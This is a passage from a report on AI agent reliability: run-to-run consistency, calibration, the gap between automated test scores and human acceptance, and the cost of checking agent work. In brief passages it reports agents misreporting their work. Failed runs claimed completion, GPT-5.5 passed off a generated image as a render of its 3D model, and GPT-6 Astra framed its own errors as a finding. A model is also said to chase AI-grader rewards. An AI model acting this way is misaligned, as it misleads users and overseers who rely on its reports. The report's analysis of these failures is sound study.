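| 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| 25.7% | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 33.2% | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 62.8% (GPT-5.5) | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
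| 68.5% | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

An outcome consistency of 0.60 means that GPT-5.5 succeeded in some runs and failed in others on 42% to 63% of the questions, depending on how evenly its results split. For the agents that scored 0.84, the range is 17% to 25%. Agents also tended to take the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit even when the result is right.

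Rabanser and colleagues report that small models are often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because large models know more ways to attempt a task. Low ability may also explain part of this, since a weak model can be consistent by failing most questions every time. On GAIA, the least accurate agent is as consistent as the most accurate one, while the two least consistent agents get about a third of the questions right. As models improve, they can answer more questions some of the time, so consistency should fall before it rises again.

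Agents handled faults and changed formats well, but reworded instructions less well. The agent with the highest overall reliability on GAIA kept 99% of its accuracy when tools failed, but only 77% when GPT-4o reworded the questions. Rewording would therefore lower its accuracy from 68.5% to about 53%.

This contrast may be partly due to the tests. In the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues published, the testing software retries a faulty call up to three times before passing the error to the agent. The chance of recovery is 30% on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. If their code works the same way, only about one faulty call in ten stays broken, so errors reached agents on about 2% of calls rather than 20%. The rewordings also weren't always equivalent to the original questions. One example in the paper asks for the population of the capital of the country where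 the Eiffel Tower stands, according to the most recent census. A rewording names Paris, which gives away part of the answer, and asks only for "recent census data".

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination, the ability to give successes higher confidence than failures, did not improve on GAIA and got worse in some of the newest models. Across pairs of one success and one failure, the most accurate agent was more confident about the success only 57% of the time, which is little better than guessing. A user of this agent would know roughly how often it fails, but its confidence would do little to show which tasks it had failed.

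The paper contradicts itself on τ-bench. According to the main text, discrimination generally improved, but according to one chart's caption, most agents' confidence carried no information about whether they were right. GPT-5.5's combined and GAIA scores imply τ-bench scores of about 0.90 for calibration and 0.72 for discrimination, which fit the main text better.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites more evidence that agents don't flag their failures. In a study of ten models running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, three quarters of the failed runs still ended with a message that the work was complete.

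The newest models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench than older ones did. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in every model. These results depend on the judgement of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and the researchers rate severity more leniently than GPT-4o's labels do. GPT-4o's instructions class exposing personal data as high severity, with a score of 6 to 8 out of 10, but the researchers count scores in that range as medium.

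### How far the results support the conclusion

Two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and the τ-bench results come from so few tasks that each one accounts for almost four percentage points of accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues also used only one scaffold per benchmark. A different scaffold might change an agent's reliability, since two settings greatly changed GPT-5.6 Sol's results on ARC-AGI-3.

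The comparison over time may also understate how consistent newer models are relative to older ones. The researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in a model's output wherever they could, but reasoning models, which in this study are mostly recent, don't have that setting. This hardly matters to customers, who can't turn the randomness off either.

The claim that reliability lags accuracy also depends on the scale. Across the 15 agents, combined accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, while combined reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability starts high because nearly all agents do well on robustness, which leaves little room for a visible rise. Comparing how far each agent falls short of a perfect score is fairer. The least reliable agent falls short by 0.31 and the most reliable by 0.13, a reduction of 58%. Their error rates are 83% and 25%, a reduction of 70%. By this measure,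 reliability still lags accuracy, but not by much.

Some of the measured improvement in reliability may simply reflect higher accuracy. The Brier score depends partly on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of it. An agent that reports its average success rate as its confidence on every task has no idea which tasks it got wrong, yet its Brier score rises from 0.75 to 0.84 as its accuracy rises from 50% to 80%. Agents' self-knowledge has therefore improved even less than the overall score suggests, which supports the researchers' conclusion.

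The overall score can also rank agents oddly. On GAIA, an agent that gets only about a quarter of the questions right scores 0.82, ahead of GPT-5.5. Rabanser and colleagues accept such results because a limited system can be dependable within its limits, and they tell users to look at the separate measures rather than the total. They also allow users to drop a measure that doesn't suit the job, such as consistency for a brainstorming tool. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends most of the same measures but rejects a combined score, and calls for setting minimum acceptable results before testing starts. That seems the better approach for a buyer, because handling time-outs well can't make up for issuing wrong refunds.

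The evidence is therefore stronger for the individual weaknesses, such as low discrimination on GAIA, than for the claim that overall reliability has barely changed. That claim depends on how the twelve measures are weighted.

### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

Two agents with the same imperfect accuracy can differ in whether their users can tell which tasks not to give them. Some people argue that reliability doesn't need separate study because developers will achieve it by making agents more capable. An agent that gets everything right is automatically consistent, and it can truthfully report complete confidence every time. In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues reply that this argument holds only at perfect accuracy. Current agents are far from that on realistic tests, and the researchers expect this to continue because people keep designing harder benchmarks.

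The point about equal accuracy is convincing, but the appeal to harder benchmarks is weaker. A retailer's refund requests stay the same when researchers write a harder test. If an agent made almost no mistakes on those requests, the retailer could use it even if it did badly on next year's benchmark. Its usefulness depends on how close it can get to perfect accuracy on that particular job, which GAIA and τ-bench can't measure.

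### Newer models

The Princeton dashboard still listed only 15 agents in late November 2026, none based on a model released after May. Other researchers have since repeated tasks with newer models, mostly to measure consistency.

In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), coding agents attempted each task five times in unfamiliar codebases. GPT-6 Astra earned full credit at least once on 36 tasks and every time on 15 of them. Claude Opus 5.5 earned it at least once on 47 tasks but every time on only 9. Opus 5.5 was therefore less consistent, even though slightly more of its runs were fully successful overall (26.6% against 23.4%). Claude Fable 5.1 varied most from run to run on individual tasks, but its good and bad runs cancelled out, so its total score was the most stable of any model.

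*OpenGameEval* (2026) found a similar gap on 84 programming tasks in a game engine. Success rates fell by about 31 percentage points when agents had to succeed in all five attempts rather than at least one. However, the models ranked in almost the same order by single-attempt accuracy as by success on all five attempts, with a correlation of 0.90. This partly supports the capability objection, because a buyer who picked the most accurate model would usually also get one of the most consistent, though its results would still vary between attempts.

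Some agents are much less consistent than others. In repeated runs of 50 tasks, *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that results varied on 18% of the tasks for the agent it labels GPT-Sol and on 46% for the one it labels Sonnet.

These results support the Princeton study's finding that agents able to do a task often can't do it every time. They don't test its claim about slow progress, because each comes from comparing models at one point in time rather than over two years. The study's findings on rewording and discrimination still need a similar check on the latest models.

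Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, followed a commercial interviewing agent over time, using 2,611 real interviews it conducted. After they adjusted for differences between the human reviewers, the agent's rated reliability rose by 0.53 standard deviations from March to August 2026. This is faster progress than the Princeton trend would suggest, but it comes from a single product and is based on reviewers' ratings rather than repeated runs of the same task. The adjustment mattered a great deal because two reviewers who scored the same batches of interviews differed by 0.79 standard deviations, more than the whole improvement.

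## Passing a test and producing work that someone would accept

An agent can pass a test on every attempt and still produce work that nobody would use. Most benchmarks use a program to grade answers, because a program is cheap and always gives the same mark for the same answer. Clients and colleagues apply other standards, and several research groups have asked people like them to judge agents' work. Agents do much worse by those standards than on automatically graded tests, though the best score on one human-judged measure rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year.

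### What an automatic grader leaves out

SWE-bench Verified, long the best-known test of coding agents, consists of 500 real issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 open-source projects. The agent gets the text of an issue and a copy of the code, and writes a patch (a proposed change to the code). The grader then runs tests to check whether the program behaves as it should.

Benchmarks that rely on such tests exclude tasks like making a confusing manual clearer, because no such test could distinguish a good answer from a bad one. The agent also receives context that an employee would often have to find. Someone has already noticed the bug, decided it was worth fixing, described it and supplied the right version of the code.

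Tests also check only what the program does. A patch can pass even if it is three times longer than necessary, ignores the project's conventions or breaks something the tests don't cover.

Models may also get an unfair advantage from their training, as with the older ARC tests. When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

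Some of the tests were also faulty. OpenAI examined the 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions. Unlike the other weaknesses, this one lowers scores, unless a model happens to produce, or has memorized, the particular solution that the tests accept. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Such flaws seem to be common. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, of eight benchmarks Epoch AI recently looked at, it verified one, found three flawed and lacked enough information to judge the other four.

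### What maintainers thought of patches that passed

In March 2026, METR published a direct comparison between SWE-bench Verified's tests and human judgement. It recruited four maintainers, who decide which changes enter an open-source project, from three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). They reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5 from late 2025. The automatic tests had passed 265 of these patches. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch, and they either accepted it or asked for changes, as they would in their normal work.

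Maintainers can be inconsistent or fussy, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had adopted. They accepted only 68% of these. METR treated that figure as the practical maximum and divided the agents' acceptance rates by it, so an agent with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the test score. Maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was about 35 points. The fixes were also small, with the human versions changing about 17 lines of code on average.

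Some rejected patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written. The reasons for rejection changed as models improved. Maintainers accepted barely more of Claude Opus 4's patches than of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many of the newer model's patches failed only on code quality, where the older model had failed the tests. Acceptance rates alone would not show this progress. The next model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, improved mainly on code quality.

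METR warns against treating the gap as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and never saw the maintainers' comments, whereas a human programmer normally revises a patch after review. The 47 human patches used for comparison had already been through that process. Better instructions might also prevent many of the complaints about style.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. That seems harsh given OpenAI's audit, but when METR checked a small sample, it found a wrongly rejected patch for only one of 27 issues. Tests that can reject a correct solution are apparently a smaller problem in practice than their number suggests, perhaps because most patches that fail them are wrong anyway.

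The study doesn't settle whether the gap is growing. Test scores rose about 10 points a year faster than the maintainers' acceptance rate, but the difference was only 4 points a year, with a very wide margin of error, among models that were the best available at their release. METR thinks the gap makes it slightly less surprising that AI tools slowed experienced programmers in its early-2025 trial.

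Some newer benchmarks are designed to grade work by a reviewer's standards. FrontierCode, from the AI company Cognition, requires code fit for a working product. On its hardest part, Claude Fable 5 scored 29.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 5.7%, according to Anthropic figures in Vellum's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained*. Scores are low under this stricter standard, but they can still double from one model to the next.

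### Freelance projects with human judges

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) uses no automatic grading. Mazeika and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) built it from real freelance projects, such as animated advertisements, floor plans, jewellery designs, data analysis and web apps. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the researchers collected 550 projects from 358 Upwork freelancers and kept 240 that were complete and reproducible. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost the client $200. The mean was 28.9 hours because some projects were very long.

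An agent gets the client's brief and input files. Three human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as at least as good a response to the brief. The automation rate is the share of projects for which a majority of the evaluators say yes.

Scale Labs reports that the evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is expected when almost every project fails. Two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how well evaluators agree about borderline work, which matters more now that agents produce more of it.

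In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. Failed projects often looked amateurish (45.6%) or were incomplete (35.7%), with missing files or videos that stopped early. By July 2026, Fable 5 had reached 15.8%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives the 16.1% first published, which covered only 218 of the projects. Even if Fable 5 had failed all the others, it would have scored 14.6%.

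*Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), from the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led the 10 November leaderboard with 41.3%. The table shows how the scores changed over time, with project counts calculated from the percentages.

| Model | When reported | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 | Setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 | Budget of up to $30 |
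| Claude Opus 4.6 | By July 2026 | 4.2% | 10 | Claude Cowork scaffold |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 | New scaffold, up to $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 | New scaffold, up to $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 | New scaffold, up to $150 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 17.9% | 43 | Up to 24 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 | Up to 24 hours |
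| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 | Up to 24 hours |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 | Up to 24 hours |

With 240 projects, chance alone could move a score of 20% by about 5 points in either direction. The order of the models that scored between 17% and 22% therefore means little, but Fable 5.2's lead is far too large to be due to chance.

### How much of the rise comes from better models?

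The Remote Labor Index became easier for agents in 2026 because the researchers gave them better equipment. In the new setup, described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, each agent works on a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, and it can click and type as well as run commands. It has up to 24 hours per project and can use a powerful graphics chip when needed. A second agent, playing a demanding client, opens the files, checks them against the brief and sends the work back for revision. The Center added this critic because agents tended to overrate their own work.

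The Center compared the new results with older models' scores from the earlier setups, so the table allows only a rough estimate of how much the new setup contributed. The number of projects rose from 10 to 20 between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, when the setup changed, but part of that rise probably came from the better model, and the much bigger increases came later.

Fable 5 had three times Opus 4.8's budget, but this probably explains only a small part of the difference between them, because Fable 5's tokens cost more and the Center chose both limits so that most projects would finish before reaching them. Fable 5.2's score is harder to interpret, because Welingelichte Kringen mentions a budget for each project but doesn't give the amount. If the setup was similar to July's, better models account for most of the rise since October 2025. A better model may also make better use of a critic's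 comments, in which case the effects of the model and the critic can't be fully separated.

### Why AI judges were too generous

Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace it with an AI judge. The judge was an agent that opened both versions of a project and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers adjusted its strictness until it passed about 3% of the projects from four older models, close to the human evaluators' 3.3%. Then they tried it on two newer models.

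| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

The Center's explanation is that judging this work requires the same skills as doing it. One brief asked for a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 made a crude, misshapen model and used an image generator to produce an attractive picture that didn't come from the model. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file and look around the model, but today's agents are poor at operating 3D software.

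How the researchers set the judge's strictness may also have contributed. Older models' failures were often obvious, so a judge could match the human pass rate without being able to spot subtle faults. Newer models produce more work that looks professional until someone examines it closely.

Even if the judge passed every acceptable project, at most 35% of the GPT-5.5 projects it passed were acceptable to the human evaluators. An agent that used this judge to decide when to stop revising would hand in a lot of unacceptable work. Training a model to score well with such a judge could make this worse. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader would reward, which may not be what the user wanted.

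The AI judge did rank the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. A company could therefore use such a judge to choose between two agents, but not to decide whether either agent's work is good enough to send to a client.

### Why longer projects weren't harder

On METR's tasks, agents fail more often as tasks get longer. The Center for AI Safety didn't find this pattern in the Remote Labor Index, where success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the time freelancers had spent on a project increased.

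This is probably because the projects come from many different trades. A skilled musician can write down the notes of a short recording fairly quickly, but current agents can't do it well. An illustration may take a person hours and an agent only minutes. When a benchmark mixes such jobs, the type of work affects success more than its length does.

This doesn't disprove the argument that errors accumulate over long tasks. Within a single type of work, such as animation or report writing, longer jobs may well be harder, even if length makes no difference across the whole collection. But it does mean that an architect or a sound engineer can't use a time horizon measured on software tasks to judge which jobs an agent can handle. People who hire freelancers would learn more from success rates for each type of work. Scale AI, which helped to develop the index, finds that agents do best on sound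 effects, logos, advertisements, reports and data gathering, according to Welingelichte Kringen. They do worst when many files have to fit together, as in a 3D model of a house that must look right from every side.

### Epoch's attempt to replace its own staff

The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that involve talking to the client, and its briefs are complete enough for a stranger to follow. Employees usually have to work out more for themselves. Epoch AI comes closer to that situation in its Automation Reports, which test AI on its own staff's recurring tasks.

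In October 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research articles, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get. Mantell and Stewart add that the models had one attempt at each task and no human help.

Hong and colleagues used a rubric that listed what they would expect from a coworker. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the lead with an average score of 65%.

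That average makes the models look closer to replacing employees than they are, because they tended to meet the easier requirements. They could suggest promising research directions, for example, but had trouble turning them into experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models it was testing. An employee who fixed everything else in the report but missed that mistake would still publish a false result.

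Other failures were matters of taste. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to learn from, but its chart was too crowded to read easily, while a human designer's was simple. The leading models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, though models with openly available weights struggled even with that work.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard for employees. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

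These results may be less discouraging than they look. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that agents can do, as it did with basic chart-making, only tasks they can't do will remain, and the headline result may stay negative even as agents take over more of the work. The list of removed tasks would then be a better sign of progress than the average score.

### GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval also compares AI work with professional work, but it gives a more favourable picture of agents. Professionals from 44 occupations supplied tasks based on their own jobs, and experts compared the results without knowing which came from a person. When OpenAI released the benchmark in September 2025, experts rated the best model's work as good as or better than the professional's on nearly half of the tasks. A month later, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index scored 2.5%.

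The main difference between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index is the type of work. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and slides, which language models produce fairly well, while many Remote Labor Index projects need video, sound or 3D models. The percentage of tasks on which agents are said to "match professionals" therefore depends heavily on how the tasks were chosen.

OpenAI has since moved to an internal version, GDPval v2, with longer assignments in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK. Without the absolute scores, nobody can tell how often the work was good enough.

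A separate version called GDPval-AA v2 ranks models with Elo ratings, based on how often one model's work beats another's. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* puts Claude Opus 5 at 1861, more than 100 points ahead of Fable 5. On the usual Elo scale, a 100-point lead means the higher-rated model wins about 64% of comparisons. It could win that often even if a client would reject both models' work.

OpenAI has also built an automatic grader for GDPval. According to the Center for AI Safety, this grader agrees with human experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agree with each other, and OpenAI says it can't fully replace them. How much this gap affects scores depends on which way the errors go. The Remote Labor Index's AI judge could have nearly tripled GPT-5.5's score while agreeing with human evaluators on 88% of its projects, because almost all the judge's mistakes would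 have favoured the agent.

### Is the gap large, or closing?

In November 2026, there was still a large gap between test scores and accepted work. The best agent failed 59% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, and no model met Epoch's standard. However, the best score on the index has doubled about every three months, as the Center for AI Safety points out. That pace can't last, since one more doubling would bring the score to 83% and another would take it past 100%.

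The sudden rise may come partly from how the index counts success. Suppose a project has 20 requirements and a client rejects the work if any one is missing. If an agent meets each requirement 92% of the time, independently of the others, the client accepts 19% of its projects. At 96%, the client accepts 44%, so a four-point improvement in the quality of the work would produce a jump about as big as the one from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2. At 65%, the average in Epoch's October tests, the client would accept almost nothing.

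Real requirements aren't independent or equally important, but the example shows why acceptance rates can stay near zero for a long time, then climb quickly. Early results on the index fit this pattern. Scale Labs found that newer models steadily produced better work than older ones, though nearly all of it still failed. A low acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence that an agent will remain useless for a job, especially if its failures are getting less serious.

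The gap seems to be closing fastest for self-contained digital work with a clear brief. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) expects progress on the Remote Labor Index and GDPval to go along with real usefulness. But it warns that even high scores wouldn't mean agents could take over whole professions, because the tasks are so well defined. Ethan Mollick, who tried Fable 5.2 before its release, calls it "almost" an artificial general intelligence in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He thinks it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, though no longer because of simple errors.

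Demand for freelance work is already shifting as AI use grows, according to OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork. A client who gave Fable 5.2 a project like those in the index would have about a 41% chance of getting acceptable work. The client would still have to examine the files to find out whether the work was acceptable, and the bathroom picture shows that a quick look may not be enough.

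## When checking an agent's work costs more than it saves

Someone who has to check everything an agent does can still save time, as long as the checks are quick. Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes. Checking the agent's version takes 20 minutes, and redoing a failed version takes 60. An error that nobody catches costs the equivalent of 600 minutes, because people have to find it later and repair the damage. The agent's own cost is small enough to ignore. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, the average cost of each option in minutes is:

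- doing the task oneself: 60
- delegating and checking: 20 + 60(1 − *p*)
- delegating without checking: 600(1 − *p*)

Delegating and checking beats doing the task oneself once *p* exceeds one third. Skipping the check pays only once *p* exceeds 96.3%.

| Agent's success rate | Delegate and check | Delegate without checking |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 62 min | 420 min |
| 50% | 50 min | 300 min |
| 90% | 26 min | 60 min |
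| 96.3% | 22 min | 22 min |
| 99% | 21 min | 6 min |

An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks cuts the time per task from 60 minutes to 26 if a person checks its work. Without those checks it saves no time, because one uncaught error in ten tasks wastes as much time as doing all ten by hand would take.

Raising an agent's success rate from 90% to 99% saves only about five minutes per task for someone who checks everything. Even with a perfect agent, this person would still spend 20 minutes checking each task, which limits the gain to a factor of three. The same improvement from 90% to 99% would take someone who never checks from no gain to a factor of ten. Large benchmark improvements can therefore have small effects at work while people still have to check, and much larger effects once they can stop.

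### Checking times on professional tasks

*GDPval* (2025), the paper that introduced OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, makes a similar calculation with estimates of real working times. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) goes through the figures. An expert takes 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's version. GPT-5 produces a draft in about 4.5 minutes, and graders preferred its draft to the expert's own work 39% of the time. If the expert redoes all the other tasks from scratch, the average time is

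4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

which makes the expert only 1.12 times faster. Asking for new drafts until one is good enough raises this to 1.39 times, but that calculation treats every draft as a fresh 39% chance. Repeated attempts at the same task tend to fail together, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

Other assumptions make the estimates too low. A draft can be good enough without being better than the expert's, and the expert can often repair a flawed one. But *Counting the Bandages* points out that an expert who reviews every GPT-5 draft can't be more than 3.56 times faster, even if all the drafts are perfect. OpenAI's GDPval announcement gave a figure of about 100 times, which counted only the model's time. GPT-5 dates from 2025 and newer models would do better, but they wouldn't raise the 3.56 limit much unless their work was also quicker to review.

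Repairs aren't always quick either. *Spreadsheet Modeling Experiments Using GPTs on Small Problem Statements* (2026) considers someone who studies a flawed spreadsheet model for ideas and then starts over. The draft helps only if both steps together take less time than building the spreadsheet from scratch. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) counts set-up, monitoring and correction as part of the time experts spend with AI, and notes that experts using AI can take longer on individual tasks than experts working alone. Different people recorded the two times, so differences between those people may explain some of the gap.

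### Which work is cheap to check

If a task takes *t* minutes by hand, a check takes *c*, and an uncaught error costs *e*, then:

- delegating and checking beats doing the task oneself when *p* > *c*/*t*
- skipping the check is cheaper still when 1 − *p* < *c*/(*e* − *t*)

The table applies these rules to four kinds of work that each take 60 minutes by hand. The costs are invented for illustration.

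| Work | Check | Uncaught error | Delegating with a check pays above | Skipping the check pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 20 min | 600 min | 33% | 96.3% |
| Background notes for a colleague | 20 min | 100 min | 33% | 50% |
| Code with good automatic tests | 5 min | 600 min | 8% | 99.1% |
| Legal or medical judgement | 50 min | 6,000 min | 83% | 99.2% |

Good tests make even a fairly weak agent worth using, because a programmer can quickly run them and discard what fails. They also raise the success rate an agent must reach before it makes sense to stop checking, since a five-minute check is worthwhile even when failures are rare. But tests are only a partial check. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, and reading code properly takes people much longer than running tests.

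Checking legal advice can take almost as long as writing it. A memo may cite real cases but misread them, and a lawyer has to read the cases to find out. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a set of interviews with Claude users, nearly half of the lawyers said they had run into AI's unreliability themselves. Yet lawyers also reported the highest rate of real benefits to their decision-making, perhaps because they use AI for the parts of their work that they can check quickly.

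### Checking only the doubtful cases

A person can check only the results that are most likely to be wrong. In the original example, a 20-minute check is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 3.7%. If an agent's confidence matched its success rate, the person could accept every result with a stated confidence above 96.3% and check the rest. This saves time only if the agent also has good discrimination, so that most of its errors are among the results it marks as doubtful.

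Suppose the agent does 100 tasks, gets 10 wrong and marks 20 as doubtful. If the doubtful tasks include 9 of the 10 errors, the person spends 400 minutes checking and 540 minutes redoing those 9 tasks, and the missed error adds another 600. That comes to 15.4 minutes per task, compared with 26 for checking everything. If the agent picks the 20 tasks at random, they will include only about 2 of the errors, and the average rises to 53 minutes.

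In this example, checking only the doubtful fifth beats checking everything if that fifth contains more than 7 of the 10 errors. The most accurate agent in Princeton's GAIA tests would probably fall well short of that, because its confidence was only slightly better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones. Improving this ability could save users more time than a few extra points of accuracy, but few benchmarks report it.

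### When employees and employers want different amounts of checking

So far, the person who decides whether to check has also borne the consequences of errors, but an employee usually bears only some of them. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this situation mathematically. A worker chooses how often to delegate a task and how much effort to put into checking. More effort catches more errors, but with diminishing returns, and the worker redoes the task after finding an error.

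The worker's expected benefit changes linearly with the share of tasks delegated, so the best choice is nearly always to delegate everything or nothing. A small change in the worker's skill or the AI's quality can therefore cause an abrupt switch from doing the work to delegating it, or from checking the AI's output to not checking it.

The original example shows how this can hurt an employer. Suppose an uncaught error still loses the company 600 minutes but loses the employee only 100. When the agent is right 45% of the time, the employee loses an average of 53 minutes with checking and 55 without, so the employee checks. When the agent improves to 55%, the averages are 47 and 45, so the employee stops checking. The company's average loss then rises from 53 minutes to 270, even though the agent has improved and the employee is behaving rationally. The agent would have to be right about 91%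 of the time for the company to lose as little time as it did with the worse agent.

Huang and colleagues conclude that AI makes workers who are good at finding errors more valuable, but may make others less valuable to their employer than they were without it. In their model, changing workers' incentives to address this can either help or harm the employer. These results show that ordinary incentives can lead to careless use of AI, but not how common such use is.

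### Checking as the scarce input

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They argue that as AI makes work cheap to produce, people's capacity to check it becomes the main limit on growth. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge increase. The cost of checking it is

wage × feedback time / experience

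where feedback time is how long the world takes to reveal whether the result was right. A programmer learns about a compiler error within milliseconds, while an investor may wait years to find out whether a start-up was a good bet. Long waits are expensive because someone remains responsible for the result throughout. Experienced people check faster, but they also earn more, so hiring experts doesn't necessarily make checking cheaper.

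Comparing the two costs gives four kinds of work:

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

In the model, an agent's work counts as productive only in the Safe Industrial Zone. In the Runaway Risk Zone, companies still have a reason to use agents without checking their work, because they keep the savings while other people bear part of the losses. Catalini and colleagues expect this zone to grow. They also expect a shortage of qualified checkers, since people learn to recognise mistakes by doing the junior work that companies are now automating.

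The theory fits the early spread of AI well. Chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code became popular quickly, and users can judge the output of each within seconds. The theory's prediction of a widening gap is less certain, because it follows largely from how the model defines the two costs. In the model, more computing power lowers the cost of automation but cannot lower the cost of checking. Proof-checking languages such as Lean already use computing power to make checking cheaper for some mathematics. The model also treats all unchecked work as worthless, but in the example above, an agent that is right 99% of the time is far more useful when its work goes unchecked.

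Catalini and colleagues discuss tools that would make checking easier, but warn against using AI to check AI, because two systems with the same blind spots will miss the same errors. The AI judge for the Remote Labor Index rated work too generously, which supports this warning.

### How much freedom users give agents

Usage data show how people make this trade-off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. At the time, Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asked users to approve each action by default, but they could choose to approve everything automatically. People who had used it fewer than 50 times chose automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had used it around 750 times chose it in more than 40%.

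Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may instead be giving the agent harder work, which needs more correction. People who didn't trust the agent may also have quit long before their 750th session, which would make trust appear to grow more than it does in individual users.

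The longest 0.1% of turns also grew, from at least about 25 minutes in early October 2025 to more than 45 minutes in early January, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds. Turn length didn't jump when new models came out, so Anthropic argues that existing models could already handle more independence than users gave them. It also cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours. But few people would leave an agent alone with a five-hour task that it fails half the time, so some of what Anthropic calls unused capacity may be reasonable caution by users.

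Anthropic's data on agents that other companies build with its models covers more kinds of work but in less detail. About 73% of these agents' actions appeared to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where approving every step takes too long. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic can't see whether a customer's staff review the work later. Almost half of the actions were in software engineering, so the averages are weak evidence about law or medicine.

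### How well people catch errors

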